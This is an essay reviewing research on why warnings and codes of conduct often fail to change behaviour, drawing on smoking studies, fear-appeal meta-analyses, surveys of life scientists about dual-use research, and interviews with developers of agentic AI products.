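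Borland and colleagues separated beliefs that minimise the risk in general (the skeptic, jungle and "worth it" classes) from a strictly self-exempting belief of the bulletproof kind. Smokers who held either type were less likely to intend to quit and less likely to try. But when the researchers considered both types together and controlled for demographic differences, only the risk-minimising beliefs still predicted fewer attempts to quit.

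An invented example shows how a belief can seem to matter and then stop mattering. Suppose that 20 percent of smokers who minimise the risk try to quit, and 40 percent of those who don't, whether or not they think they are personally immune. Suppose also that 80 percent of the "immune" smokers minimise the risk, but only 30 percent of the others do. The share of each group that tries to quit is then

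"immune" smokers: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%

other smokers: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

In this example, feeling immune has no effect on whether smokers try to quit. It appears to cut attempts by ten percentage points only because more of the smokers who feel immune also minimise the risk.

This counts against the simple explanation that people accept a warning, exempt themselves and therefore do nothing. Smokers' opinions of the warning, and of whether the danger is worth it, better predicted who would try to quit than self-exemption did. The evidence isn't conclusive. Borland and colleagues compared a group of risk-minimising beliefs with a single self-exempting one, and one question usually measures an attitude less accurately than several do, which makes a real effect easier to miss. The risk-minimising beliefs also didn't consistently predict attempts once the researchers controlled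 for other known predictors. Neither type of belief consistently predicted who would stay off cigarettes after trying to quit.

Attempts to show people directly that they are not exempt have also been disappointing. A doctor can make a warning personal by showing a smoker how much carbon monoxide is in his breath or how well his lungs work. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2019 Cochrane review that found little evidence that such feedback helps people quit in the long term. If feeling exempt were the main obstacle to quitting, this feedback should help a good deal, although smokers who get a good result may become more confident.

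Worry may matter more than estimates of risk. In *The Effects of Warning Smokers on Perceived Risk, Worry, and Motivation* (2009), researchers gave smokers handheld computers for two weeks, and some read statements about the consequences of smoking whenever the device signalled. Jenkins and colleagues see the experiment as some evidence that getting smokers to think and worry about their habit encourages them to try to quit.

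### What happens to the beliefs when people quit or relapse

If exemption beliefs and similar beliefs are excuses, people should drop them after quitting and take them up again after a relapse. The international survey that Borland and colleagues used provides a test of this because it followed the same people over time. One analysis covered about 3,000 smokers interviewed three times between 2002 and 2004. Most smoked throughout. About 170 had quit by the second interview and were still not smoking at the third, and about 105 had quit by the second but relapsed by the third.

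The analysis covered two kinds of belief, each scored from 1 to 5. Functional beliefs are about what smoking does for the smoker, such as helping concentration. Risk-minimising beliefs include the idea that doctors exaggerate the medical evidence.

The beliefs of people who kept smoking barely changed. Among people who quit, agreement with the functional beliefs fell by 0.62 points in those who stayed off cigarettes and 0.56 in those who later relapsed. After relapse, the second group's agreement rose by 0.43 points, nearly to its original level. Agreement with the risk-minimising beliefs fell by only about 0.2 points in both groups. It rose again after relapse, but the rise was statistically significant only when the researchers repeated the analysis with a later set of interviews.

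Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, and *Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India* found a similar one. Functional beliefs weakened among Indian smokers who quit, stayed steady among those who kept smoking and strengthened among those who also took up other tobacco products.

But people may change their answers after quitting because their experience has changed, not because they have given up an excuse. "Smoking is an important part of your life" becomes false when someone stops smoking. An ex-smoker may also discover that he can concentrate well without cigarettes, and a man who relapses during a stressful month may find that smoking does calm him. The beliefs that changed most were the ones experience could most easily alter, while beliefs about the medical evidence, which quitting gives nobody a reason to revise, changed least.

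The researchers concluded that behaviour probably changes beliefs rather than the reverse, partly because the beliefs of people who had quit didn't predict who would relapse. This test was weak because it involved fewer than 300 people, too few to rule out a fairly large effect, and all of them had already quit. A belief could stop people from trying to quit even if it doesn't affect whether those who try succeed.

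In the same data, people who would later quit already agreed less with both sorts of belief at the first interview, when everyone was still smoking, than people who would carry on. This suggests that beliefs do matter before people quit. The future quitters can't have been adjusting their beliefs to fit a decision they hadn't yet carried out, although some may already have been thinking about it. Together with Borland and colleagues' results, this makes it likely that playing down the danger makes people somewhat less likely to try to quit, and that continuing to smoke gives them a reason to go on playing it down.

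### Reducing the need for an excuse

Surveys can't settle the direction of cause and effect, because researchers can't randomly assign people to quit. But researchers can randomly assign people to an exercise that should reduce their need for excuses. According to self-affirmation theory, people deny risks partly to protect their view of themselves as sensible and good. *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention?* gives the example of a smoker who first thinks about being a good parent. He can then admit that smoking is harming him without feeling like a bad person, so he has less need to play down his risk of cancer.

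In a typical experiment, half the participants reflect on a value important to them, the other half do a neutral task, and then everyone reads the same warning. If the first half take the warning more seriously, the others were probably being defensive. If the first half also change their behaviour more, defensiveness was probably keeping the others from changing theirs, so an excuse can also cause inaction.

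Social Science Space's *Restoring Self-Worth Encourages Healthy Behaviors* (2015) describes an early study in which researchers showed factory workers a leaflet about quitting smoking. Of the workers who had done a self-worth exercise, 59 percent took the leaflet with them, compared with 37 percent of the rest, but taking a leaflet is a much smaller step than quitting.

In *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change*, Harris, Epton and colleagues combined 144 tests of whether people accepted messages about various health risks, intended to change and did change. They found small but reliable benefits. A second meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), also found effects on intentions and behaviour, but studies with larger effects on intentions didn't have larger effects on behaviour. This doesn't fit well with the theory, which most naturally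 predicts that people accept the warning, then decide to change, then act. Self-affirmation may work in some other way, for instance by making people more confident that they can change. A more recent review, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, still describes the effects on health behaviour as small and notes that they can take time to appear.

The results for quitting itself are weaker. *A Pilot Test of Self-Affirmations to Promote Smoking Cessation* added affirmations to a national text-message programme for people trying to quit. Six weeks later, 6 percent of the people who received affirmations said they had quit (39 of 650), compared with 5.2 percent of those who did not (32 of 611), a difference small enough to be due to chance. But people who signed up had already accepted that they should quit, so they may have had little defensiveness for the affirmations to reduce.

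Builders would be difficult to help with self-affirmation. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, a review of research on public service announcements, reports that self-affirmation fails if the value people affirm is less important to them than the one under threat. A scientist who has spent twenty years working on a technology may have few values that matter more to her than that work. She might also affirm her honesty or her concern for humanity, and so strengthen her belief that people like her can be trusted with the technology.

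### What each explanation means for warnings

If the beliefs cause inaction, warnings should contradict them, starting with the ones that matter most. Warnings to smokers should then focus less on telling them they are not immune and more on how large the danger is and whether cigarettes are worth it. Jenkins and colleagues report that researchers suggest stressing the relative risks of smoking, early death and the poor quality of life that comes with smoking-related disease. An equivalent warning to builders would give the likelihood of a disaster and dispute the benefits they expect, rather than only telling them they are not special.

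If the beliefs are excuses, contradicting them may just lead people to find better excuses. Smokers in the international survey agreed less with risk-minimising beliefs than with functional ones, perhaps because decades of public education have made it hard to claim that smoking is safe. Functional beliefs, such as that smoking is enjoyable, are harder to disprove. In the same way, strong evidence that a technology is dangerous might move its builders from "it is safe" to "it is worth the risk" without stopping their work.

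On this view, making it easier to stop would be more effective, and the beliefs would change afterwards. For example, a funder could pay researchers to move to safer projects, and those who moved would no longer need to defend the old ones. The researchers who followed the smokers instead proposed rebutting the most common excuses in advance, until changing behaviour was the easiest remaining way to relieve the discomfort. This might work if people had only a few excuses, but Oakes and colleagues tested 18, and smokers can invent more.

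The evidence from smoking supports the view that exemption beliefs both cause inaction and excuse it. Warnings that correct people's view of the danger probably lead to some more attempts to quit, but people who still have strong reasons to smoke will also have strong reasons to disbelieve the warnings.

### What does not carry over to organisations

Smokers are in some ways an easy audience for warnings. Most regret having started, so a warning urges them to do something they already half want to do. Most builders, by contrast, presumably like their work and are proud of it. Nicotine addiction makes it hard for smokers to quit even after they decide to, but a company's investors, contracts and salaries could make stopping at least as hard.

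Smokers and homeowners with radon hold exemption beliefs about harm to themselves. The finding that self-exempting beliefs matter little can't be applied to builders of dangerous technology who think abstaining is futile, because nobody in these studies held that belief.

Opinion within an organisation can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 30 of a laboratory's 100 employees think its work is too dangerous, and 20 of those 30 resign. The share of doubters falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, and a survey would show growing confidence. Studies of smokers avoid this problem by following the same people over time, and a study of laboratories would have to keep following employees who left.

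Finally, an organisation may give reasons that nobody in it sincerely believes. A smoker who says that exercise protects him is probably trying to convince himself, but a company's claim that its safeguards are better than its rivals' may have been written by its publicity department for regulators. Tobacco companies' internal documents show that they invested heavily in public relations designed to give smokers a rationale for continuing. Dissonance theory explains why smokers wanted a rationale, but the companies supplied it simply to sell cigarettes.

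## What general warnings and codes of conduct do to behaviour

A warning can leave a smoker more worried about his health, or determined to quit, without changing how much he smokes. Researchers who test warnings often measure only the worry or the determination, because a questionnaire can record either within minutes, while measuring behaviour can take weeks.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles on fear appeals, which are messages that try to scare people into following advice by describing what could happen if they don't. These appeals generally improved people's attitudes and made them more likely to intend to get vaccinated. But only one of the studies measured behaviour. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

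Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals improved people's scores on measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw a fear appeal would score better than someone from the comparison group about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the appeal had no effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, because the average mixes attitudes, intentions and behaviour, we can't tell from it how much people's behaviour changed.

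Avishai, Brewer and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Analysis of Mechanisms of Action in Behavioral Interventions*, cite a meta-analysis that separated these outcomes. Interventions that made people feel more threatened changed their intentions by 0.31 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.23. Interventions that changed how people saw the risks of smoking changed smoking by only 0.11, or about 53 times in 100 by the same calculation. These figures exclude another 133 studies in which researchers tried but failed to change how people saw the threat, so a typical campaign probably changes behaviour less.

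Research on product labels also needs to measure outcomes separately, because a label can succeed at one and fail at the next. Argo and Main (2004) therefore ran separate meta-analyses for attention, reading and comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance. Purmehdi and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers*, collected 243 effect sizes from 66 articles because they thought several earlier meta-analyses had left many questions about labels unanswered.

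### A trial of cigarette pack warnings

General warnings can change behaviour. The best evidence is *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016), in which Brewer, Hall and colleagues recruited 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina and labelled their cigarette packs for four weeks. About half the smokers, chosen at random, got one of the text warnings that American law already required on the side of the pack. The rest got a text warning with a picture of some harm caused by smoking, covering the top half of the front and back.

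| Outcome | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to quit during the trial | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Had not smoked for at least 7 days at the end | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| Intention to quit (1 to 4) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Fear caused by the warning (1 to 5) | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Perceived likelihood of harm from smoking (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Picture warning labels led about six more smokers in every 100 to try to quit, although the true figure could plausibly be between two and ten. The labels had a similar effect on smokers of different incomes, races and levels of education. Nobody tailored them to individual smokers, so this is good evidence that a message addressed to everyone can work.

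Both groups had a warning on their packs, so the trial shows what a bigger, more frightening warning adds but can't show how either compares with no warning. In the text-only group, about 26 percent had tried to quit in the month before the trial, compared with 34 percent during it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that answering questions about smoking may have made people in both groups think about it more. Asking every week may also have picked up attempts that people would otherwise have forgotten.

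The smokers reported their own attempts to quit, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. They may also have been keener to quit than most smokers, since 3,583 other eligible people declined to take part.

A later trial recruited smokers who were less willing to change. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) studied 357 daily smokers in San Diego who weren't ready to quit. For three months, they bought cigarettes through the researchers in ordinary American packs, blank packs or packs with graphic warnings from Australia. Those with graphic warnings thought about quitting more often than those with ordinary packs. But by the end, 5.5 percent of them had gone 30 days without smoking, compared with 4.7 percent of those with ordinary packs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All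 three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day.

Builders of a dangerous technology are probably more like the San Diego smokers, since few builders are looking for a reason to stop. But the result isn't strong evidence that warnings fail with such people. Only 16 people in the whole trial had quit, too few to detect a benefit as small as the one Brewer and colleagues found. Many participants also got a large share of their cigarettes elsewhere, in packs without the new warnings.

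Even a small effect can be worth having if the audience is large. Brewer and colleagues cite an American advertising campaign, Tips from Former Smokers, that raised the share of smokers who tried to quit by 3.7 percentage points. That was an estimated 1.64 million attempts, and 220,000 people quit. Three months of advertisements cost $54 million, or about $245 for each person who quit. A smoker who quits benefits whatever other smokers do, but persuading one builder of dangerous technology to stop may achieve little if another takes her place.

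### Whether changed beliefs explain the change in behaviour

By the end of the pack trial, smokers who saw pictures and those who didn't gave the same average answer about how likely harm was. This suggests that the pictures didn't work by convincing smokers they were more likely to be harmed. The smokers who saw pictures did feel more fear and disgust, think more about the warnings and talk about them more with other people.

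Avishai and colleagues looked at this in a separate trial with 719 smokers in California. For three weeks, half had messages on their packs about chemicals in cigarette smoke, such as uranium, and the diseases they cause. The other half had messages asking them not to drop cigarette butts. By the end, smokers who saw the chemical messages were more likely to stub out a cigarette early to smoke less, by 0.22 standard deviations. Yet the messages had no detectable effect on how likely or serious these smokers thought smoking-related disease was, or on whether they thought they could quit.

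Avishai and colleagues suggest that the messages reminded smokers of what they already believed. In an experiment with 135 other smokers, the same messages made them think of the dangers of smoking but did not make them rate those dangers as greater. In the trial, the messages mainly affected smokers who had said at the start that smoking-related disease was both likely and serious.

The evidence that reminders explain the effect is weaker than the evidence that beliefs didn't change. The researchers tested 18 combinations of beliefs and found five statistically significant results, where chance alone would produce about one. They calculated that five was too many to be a coincidence, but they treated the tests as independent, even though all of them used the same measure of smoking and many shared questions about beliefs. One of the five also went against the usual theories, because smokers'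 estimates of their risk predicted their behaviour when they expected quitting to be unpleasant, not when they expected it to be easy.

Beliefs about risk can still matter. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, describes a study of smokers in four countries between 2002 and 2015. Concern for their own health was the reason they gave most often for thinking about quitting, and the reason most strongly associated with a later attempt. Smokers may already have this concern before they see a label, and the label may help them act on it.

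If that is right, the timing of a warning matters a lot. Brewer and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day could see the label about 600 times a month, usually just before lighting a cigarette. A builder might read an open letter once, on a day when she has nothing to decide. She might respond better to a reminder on the form she fills in before starting a risky experiment. But a reminder can only bring back a belief she already holds, so it would do little for a builder who has always thought the danger is in other people's laboratories.

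### General and specific wording

Before 1985, cigarette advertisements in the United States carried the general warning that smoking "is dangerous to your health". Loken and Howard-Pitney (1988), in *Effectiveness of Cigarette Advertisements on Women*, tested whether more specific warnings would work better. They showed eight cigarette advertisements to 115 college women, 27 of whom smoked. Some women saw the general warning on every advertisement, while others saw eight specific warnings, such as that "your smoking" significantly raises the chance of coronary heart disease.

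Women found the advertisements less attractive with specific warnings than with the general warning. On a scale from −48 to +48, their average ratings were 7.1 with specific warnings and 11.4 with the general one. The gap was wider among smokers (3.5 against 12.3), but those groups had only 13 and 14 women. Including an attractive model in the advertisement made more difference than either kind of warning.

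Specific wording didn't change what the women believed about the harms of smoking, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone smoked less. We also can't be sure that the specific wording was what made the advertisements less appealing, because one group read the same familiar sentence eight times while the other read eight new ones. Several of the new warnings also addressed the reader directly, and two weren't about health. One of these gave the share of adults who smoke, and the other linked smoking to poor results at school.

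Another result from the experiment fits the idea that reminders matter. Loken and Howard-Pitney asked half the women about the hazards of smoking before showing them any advertisements. These women rated the advertisements' attractiveness at 7.3, compared with 11.0 among women asked about buying records. Asking about the hazards therefore had about as much effect as the specific warnings.

People can also learn something new from a specific warning. After Australia introduced a pack warning about blindness, smokers there became more likely to know that smoking causes it. A builder who already agrees that her technology is dangerous might similarly learn from a warning that names a particular way an experiment can go wrong, though she may not act on what she learns.

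Wording that emphasises the reader's own risk may do more to change behaviour. In one study that Tannenbaum and colleagues describe, some women read that one woman in fourteen would develop breast cancer, while others read the same figure with the reminder "You also run that risk!" Across the meta-analysis, messages that stressed personal susceptibility without stressing the severity of the harm improved intentions and behaviour but not attitudes. Campaigners who measured only attitudes could therefore reject the wording most likely to change behaviour.

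### Codes of ethics for software developers

A professional code of ethics is like a general warning because it describes what everyone in a profession should avoid without identifying who is likely to do it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, publishes a code that asks computing professionals to avoid harm and be honest about the risks of their systems.

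McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and said what they would do. Telling some of them to consider the code when they answered had no observed effect compared with a control group.

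This is discouraging because the test should have been easy. The participants had just been reminded of the code and had nothing to lose by answering ethically. A developer with a real deadline and an impatient manager has more reason to ignore the code.

Still, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. If half of the 168 participants were told to consider the code, comparing the two groups on a single problem would miss an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, the average for fear appeals, slightly more than half the time. Some participants may also have already known the ethical answer and so learned nothing from the code.

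Codes might change what happens in a company without changing anyone's answers to a questionnaire, and this kind of experiment can't detect that. An engineer who objects to a project could cite the code to her manager, who may find a professional standard harder to dismiss than a personal opinion. An employer could also write the code into contracts.

### When people comply

People respond better to a frightening message when it gives them something effective to do. *Threatening communication*, a re-analysis of research on fear appeals, found only six studies that measured behaviour and varied both how threatening the message was and how effective the recommended action seemed. In those studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people thought they could do something effective about it (an effect of 0.31). Tannenbaum and colleagues, using a much larger collection of studies, concluded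 that fear appeals still work without this reassurance, but less well. The six studies are more relevant to behaviour, but six is a small number to base a rule on.

Chu (1966), one of the older experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, measured what people did after they read a threatening message recommending a single action. The effect varied widely with how much reason the message gave to think the action would work. It was 0.36 when the message gave little reason, 0.52 when it gave more, and 1.71 when it gave the most. Each comparison involved more than 200 people.

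A warning such as "This technology could cause a catastrophe" contains no advice about what to do. A builder who takes it seriously may think her only option is to abandon her work, and may doubt that this would help if others carried on. If the warning included advice to have an outside expert review each risky experiment, she could do something useful without giving up her career. More builders would probably comply, but they would be making a smaller change, and a review might not make the technology safe.

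Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were more effective when they recommended one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended repeated ones, such as exercising. A builder who leaves a field may have to keep turning down job offers and funding for years, which makes leaving more like exercising than getting vaccinated.

Avishai and colleagues report that interventions that made people feel more at risk had an effect of 0.88 if they also made acting seem less burdensome, and 0.35 if they did not. This is another reason to pay builders to move to safer work as well as warn them.

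Familiarity can weaken a warning because people may already have a settled opinion of the danger. In a 1974 study by Smart and Fejer, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, warnings about marijuana had almost no effect on non-users' intentions (−0.05) and a slightly unfavourable effect on users' (−0.17). A warning about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. Participants had no experience or friends' stories to weigh against that warning, whereas builders have plenty of both.

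People can also get used to a warning. The review of graphic tobacco warnings describes research in Australia, Canada and Britain, where pack warnings lost impact over time. Alternating between two sets of warnings didn't seem to slow the decline, though making them larger may have helped. Builders who have read similar open letters for years may have stopped noticing them, and a new letter with different signatures might not change that.

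### Why large gains make a builder harder to move

Unlike a smoker who quits, a builder who stops makes a sacrifice mainly for strangers, and the size of what she gives up affects how much a warning can achieve. Suppose that people stop doing something when the loss they expect from an accident is greater than what they expect to gain by carrying on. A warning doubles their estimate of the chance of an accident from 1 to 2 percent, and each of them would count an accident as a loss of $1 million. Their expected loss then rises from

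1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000

to

2% × $1,000,000 = $20,000

The warning changes the decisions only of people who stand to gain between $10,000 and $20,000. A builder who stands to gain $500,000 will carry on unless she thinks the chance of an accident is above 50 percent. She may believe the warning as much as everyone else does, in which case a researcher who measured only beliefs would conclude that it worked equally well on her.

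The example simplifies how real builders make decisions. Some care a great deal about strangers and would count an accident as a far greater loss than $1 million. Others would work on the technology for very little money because it fascinates them. But the example shows why a warning that persuades shoppers to switch to a safer cleaning product at the same price may have no effect on a company with billions of dollars at stake.

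The example also shows how enforcement differs from persuasion. Participants in the pack trials faced no penalty for ignoring the warnings, and most software developers don't need a licence, so they can ignore the ACM's code and still practise. If a regulator fined builders $2 million for unsafe work and caught half of those responsible, the expected fine would be $1 million, twice what the builder in the example stands to gain. That would give her a reason to stop even if she were certain that her project would never cause an accident, as long as she thought the regulator might judge it unsafe.

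## Scientists and developers who place the danger in other people's work

Scientists and developers weigh the danger of their work against what they gain from it only if they think the work is dangerous. Biologists have argued about who should think so since the early 2000s, when several publications drew attention to dual-use research, which has a beneficial purpose but could also help someone cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus evades a vaccine could help doctors improve the vaccine or help a terrorist get around it. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, a 2025 article about Latin America, points out that the problem involves both the people who do the research and the people who later misuse it. A biologist can therefore agree that dual-use research is dangerous but attribute the danger to the people who misuse it.

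Scientists who don't see their work as dangerous may not know that anyone expects them to consider whether it is. They may know but be unable to tell which work counts, or think that checking is someone else's job. Or they may have considered the question and concluded, correctly, that their work is safe. The remedy depends on the reason. Training might help scientists who don't know about the expectation, a clearer definition might help those who can't tell which work counts, and naming a person in charge might help when scientists leave the checking to others. Scientists whose work is safe don't need any of these remedies.

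### How many life scientists overlook the danger

The US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) surveyed life scientists in 2007 and published the results in a 2009 report. They emailed 10,000 AAAS members, according to the National Academies' *Approach*, the report's methods chapter. Of these, 1,570 (15.7 percent) completed the questionnaire and another 384 answered part of it. The survey committee warned against generalising from the respondents to all American life scientists, partly because those who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

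The questionnaire defined dual-use research and asked scientists whether any of their current research had dual-use potential. It then described seven types of experiment that a federal advisory board had said might need special review, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, and asked the scientists whether their own research included any of them.

According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, 82 of the 1,376 researchers who answered both questions said that it did. Thirty percent of those 82, or about 25 people, did not consider their research dual-use. The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of all the answers:

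| | Called their research dual-use | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said it included a listed type of experiment | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| Said it did not | 158 | 1,136 | 1,294 |

In the survey, about 70 percent of the scientists whose work fell into one of the seven listed categories regarded it as dual-use. Engel-Glatter and Ienca (2017), in *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, mistakenly write that most did not. The mistake may come from a different comparison in the National Academy of Sciences' press release, *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism*, which reports that fewer than half of the scientists who called their research dual-use placed it in one of those categories. In the table, that share is 57 out of 215, or about 27 percent.

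Some scientists in the survey do experiments that are on the experts' list but don't call them dual-use, and they may be missing a danger that the experts see. About six times as many call their research dual-use although it isn't on the list, and they see a danger that the experts left out.

Still, 30 percent could be much too low. The scientists classified their own research, so anyone who did listed experiments without recognising them is among the 1,136 people who answered no to both questions. The committee thought that some respondents may not have read the list, which was long and technical. If just 50 of the 1,136 were doing listed experiments without realising it, the share who failed to see such work as dual-use would be

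(25 + 50) / (82 + 50) ≈ 57%

So it may be true that most scientists doing this work overlook the danger, but the survey doesn't show it.

Scientists doing listed experiments didn't seem to play down the danger in general. In the National Academies' *Additional Data and Analysis*, respondents doing these experiments put the chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years at 31 percent on average, compared with 25 percent among other researchers. The difference is small given how widely the answers varied.

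### Scientists who changed course without being told to

The same survey contains good evidence that some scientists apply the warning to themselves. Of the 1,744 who answered a question about their own conduct, 260 (15 percent) said they had changed how they did or managed research because they worried that someone might use it for bioterrorism. The most common change was to talk less about their work, which 156 had done. Sixty-nine had decided against a project or experiment, 49 had left an area of research, and 38 had modified a manuscript.

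Most of the committee hadn't expected as many as 260 scientists to report taking such steps. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed, by a show of hands, that fewer than ten American life scientists had done so. Even if nobody who ignored the survey had changed anything, the 260 would still be 2.6 percent of the 10,000 scientists invited.

Thirty-eight percent of those who called their research dual-use had made a change, compared with 11 percent of those who did not. We would expect this if people act on a warning once they apply it to themselves. But dropping an experiment for security reasons would also make a scientist more likely to call her research dual-use.

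According to the press release, some scientists acted even without guidelines or government restrictions. Others may have been responding partly to the law. The United States regulates work with "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Of the respondents who had worked with select agents, 24 percent reported a change, compared with 11 percent of those who had not. In an earlier and much smaller survey by Fischer (2006), all 28 scientists who responded had dropped at least one project because of the select agent rules.

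Some of the changes may rest on the belief that the danger comes from other people. Seventy-two respondents had decided against collaborating with particular scientists or students, and a few wrote comments that treated foreign researchers as the threat. The committee found these comments disturbing, and its chair, Ronald Atlas, said that some scientists might be overreacting by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. A scientist who does this has acted on the warning without concluding that anything is wrong with her own experiments.

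### Whether scientists know what others expect of them

Many respondents in 2007 knew little about the rules of their own profession. Eighty-two percent thought that scientific societies should have a code of conduct for dual-use research, but 66 percent didn't know whether they belonged to a society that had one. Eighty-five respondents who thought they did named the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members.

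In 2012, two research teams published studies in which they had engineered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals. The studies caused a long public controversy, so scientists could less plausibly claim not to know that research could be misused. Engel-Glatter and Ienca interviewed 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013. All of them knew about the debate, but almost none had considered whether anybody could misuse their own research.

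This is strong evidence that people can know a warning well without applying it to themselves, although 19 people are too few to show how common that is. If anything, these scientists may have thought about the subject more than most, because the invitation said the interviews were about biosafety and biosecurity.

All 19 interviewees had, however, thought about accidents in their own laboratories. Engel-Glatter and Ienca suggest that Switzerland's tight safety regulations are part of the reason. A scientist who follows safety rules every day can hardly avoid asking what could go wrong in her own laboratory, but none of the interviewees had any training in dual-use issues.

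In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 researchers at an American university in early 2022. Most answered questions about one of three risks, chosen at random: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of biological material, or the release of information that others could misuse. They said how often they considered that risk in their own laboratory and how often a typical scientist in their field should do so.

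About 80 percent considered the risk less often than they thought a typical scientist should. Only 7 of 25 met their own standard for accidents, 8 of 28 for information and 2 of 31 for deliberate misuse. These researchers must have known the norm, since they had just stated it. But some may have made it up on the spot, because it is easy to say that scientists should think about misuse every month.

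The researchers may have known that they should think about misuse but not how to do it. Seventy percent had been trained on accidents, compared with 13 percent on deliberate misuse and 7 percent on the release of information. But training doesn't fully explain the results, because researchers met their standard about as often for information as for accidents.

The survey also doesn't show that these people thought they were exempt. Its questions were about what a typical scientist should do, not what the participant herself should do. A researcher who fell short might have believed her laboratory was an exception or admitted she was neglecting a duty.

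### Categories that are hard to apply

Even scientists who want to follow a norm may not know which research it covers. A quarter of the respondents in the 2007 survey said they had worked with select agents at some point, but the committee calculated that fewer than 10 percent of American life scientists could legally be working with them. Some respondents had probably done so before registration became compulsory, or had used amounts too small to need it. Others may not have known what was on the list, which the questionnaire didn't include. Scientists who are unsure whether they have handled a listed agent will find it even harder to judge whether someone could misuse their results.

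Terminology also confused several of the Swiss interviewees. German uses one noun, *Biosicherheit*, for preventing both accidents and misuse, and even some interviewees who weren't German speakers mixed up the two. Once the interviewer had explained the difference, almost all of them immediately saw why misuse mattered. A clear explanation may therefore be enough to get scientists to take misuse seriously, though these scientists had already taken the bird flu controversy seriously without relating it to their own work.

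Vagueness could also explain why the 25 Americans didn't call their listed experiments dual-use. The committee suggested that they may have disagreed with the list, or understood it as a way to identify research that might be dual-use. Neither the advisory board nor the committee that first proposed such a list assumed that every experiment on it would be dual-use.

Researchers could test this explanation by giving half the scientists in a group a short definition and the other half the same definition with worked examples. If the second half recognised more of their own research as dual-use, confusion would be part of the problem. Everyone in the 2007 survey got the same definition, so its results can't separate people who were confused from people who disagreed.

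### Leaving the danger to someone else

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for preventing harm when other people could prevent it too. It can cancel out the benefit of having several people check for danger. Suppose that one careful reviewer, working alone, would catch 80 percent of dangerous projects. If a laboratory appoints three reviewers and each relaxes because of the other two, so that each catches only 40 percent, together they will catch

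1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 78%

The laboratory has tripled the number of reviewers and is slightly less safe.

Most of the Swiss interviewees thought individual scientists were not responsible for what others later did with their results. One said that the inventors of cars aren't to blame for road deaths either. Some who held this view also complained that scientists usually aren't aware enough of their social responsibility.

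Fewer of the researchers surveyed by Greene and colleagues denied responsibility. At least 71 percent agreed that it was unofficially their job to consider each of the three risks, and 93 percent agreed for the release of information. Faculty strongly agreed that it was also officially their job, while students, postdocs and staff had mixed opinions. Faculty also met their own standard more often (8 of 19, compared with 9 of 65). This may be because people pay more attention to a danger when considering it is officially their job, but faculty are also older and more experienced, and 19 is a small sample.

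Companies divide up work more finely than university laboratories do, so each employee has more people to leave the danger to. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who built agentic AI products, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. All had some experience dealing with their products' risks, so they were probably more aware of danger than most developers.

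The risks the developers raised were mostly about whether the product would work and whether customers could trust it. Nineteen talked about inaccuracy, 16 about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information. They paid less attention to wider harms, such as job losses. Lee and colleagues also count users' privacy among the neglected harms, but 14 developers did worry about leaks, so the neglect is clearer for jobs.

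Lee and colleagues stress that the developers may have known about the wider harms. They think the company's ways of identifying risks centred on making the product useful and getting people to use it, so developers had few occasions to raise anything else. The interviews may also have kept attention on the products, because each developer had chosen beforehand the principles that were most concerning for their product and was probably inclined to keep talking about it.

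The evidence that developers left risks to other people is more direct, because they said so. Fifteen of the 35 developers described risks that came from another team's components or that they saw as outside their responsibility. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Another thought the office worker using the product was to blame if it didn't work well. A third developer had found a vulnerability in another team's tool, but fixing it wasn't a priority for that team.

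Sometimes each team can truthfully say that its own part is safe. One developer described an agent with access to both a confidential sales database and a web search engine. Neither is dangerous alone, but the agent could leak secrets by including them in a search query. The developer's team noticed this and prevented the agent from using the two together. If nobody had been responsible for the combination, the people who built the database and the people who built the search tool could each have checked their own work carefully and missed the problem.

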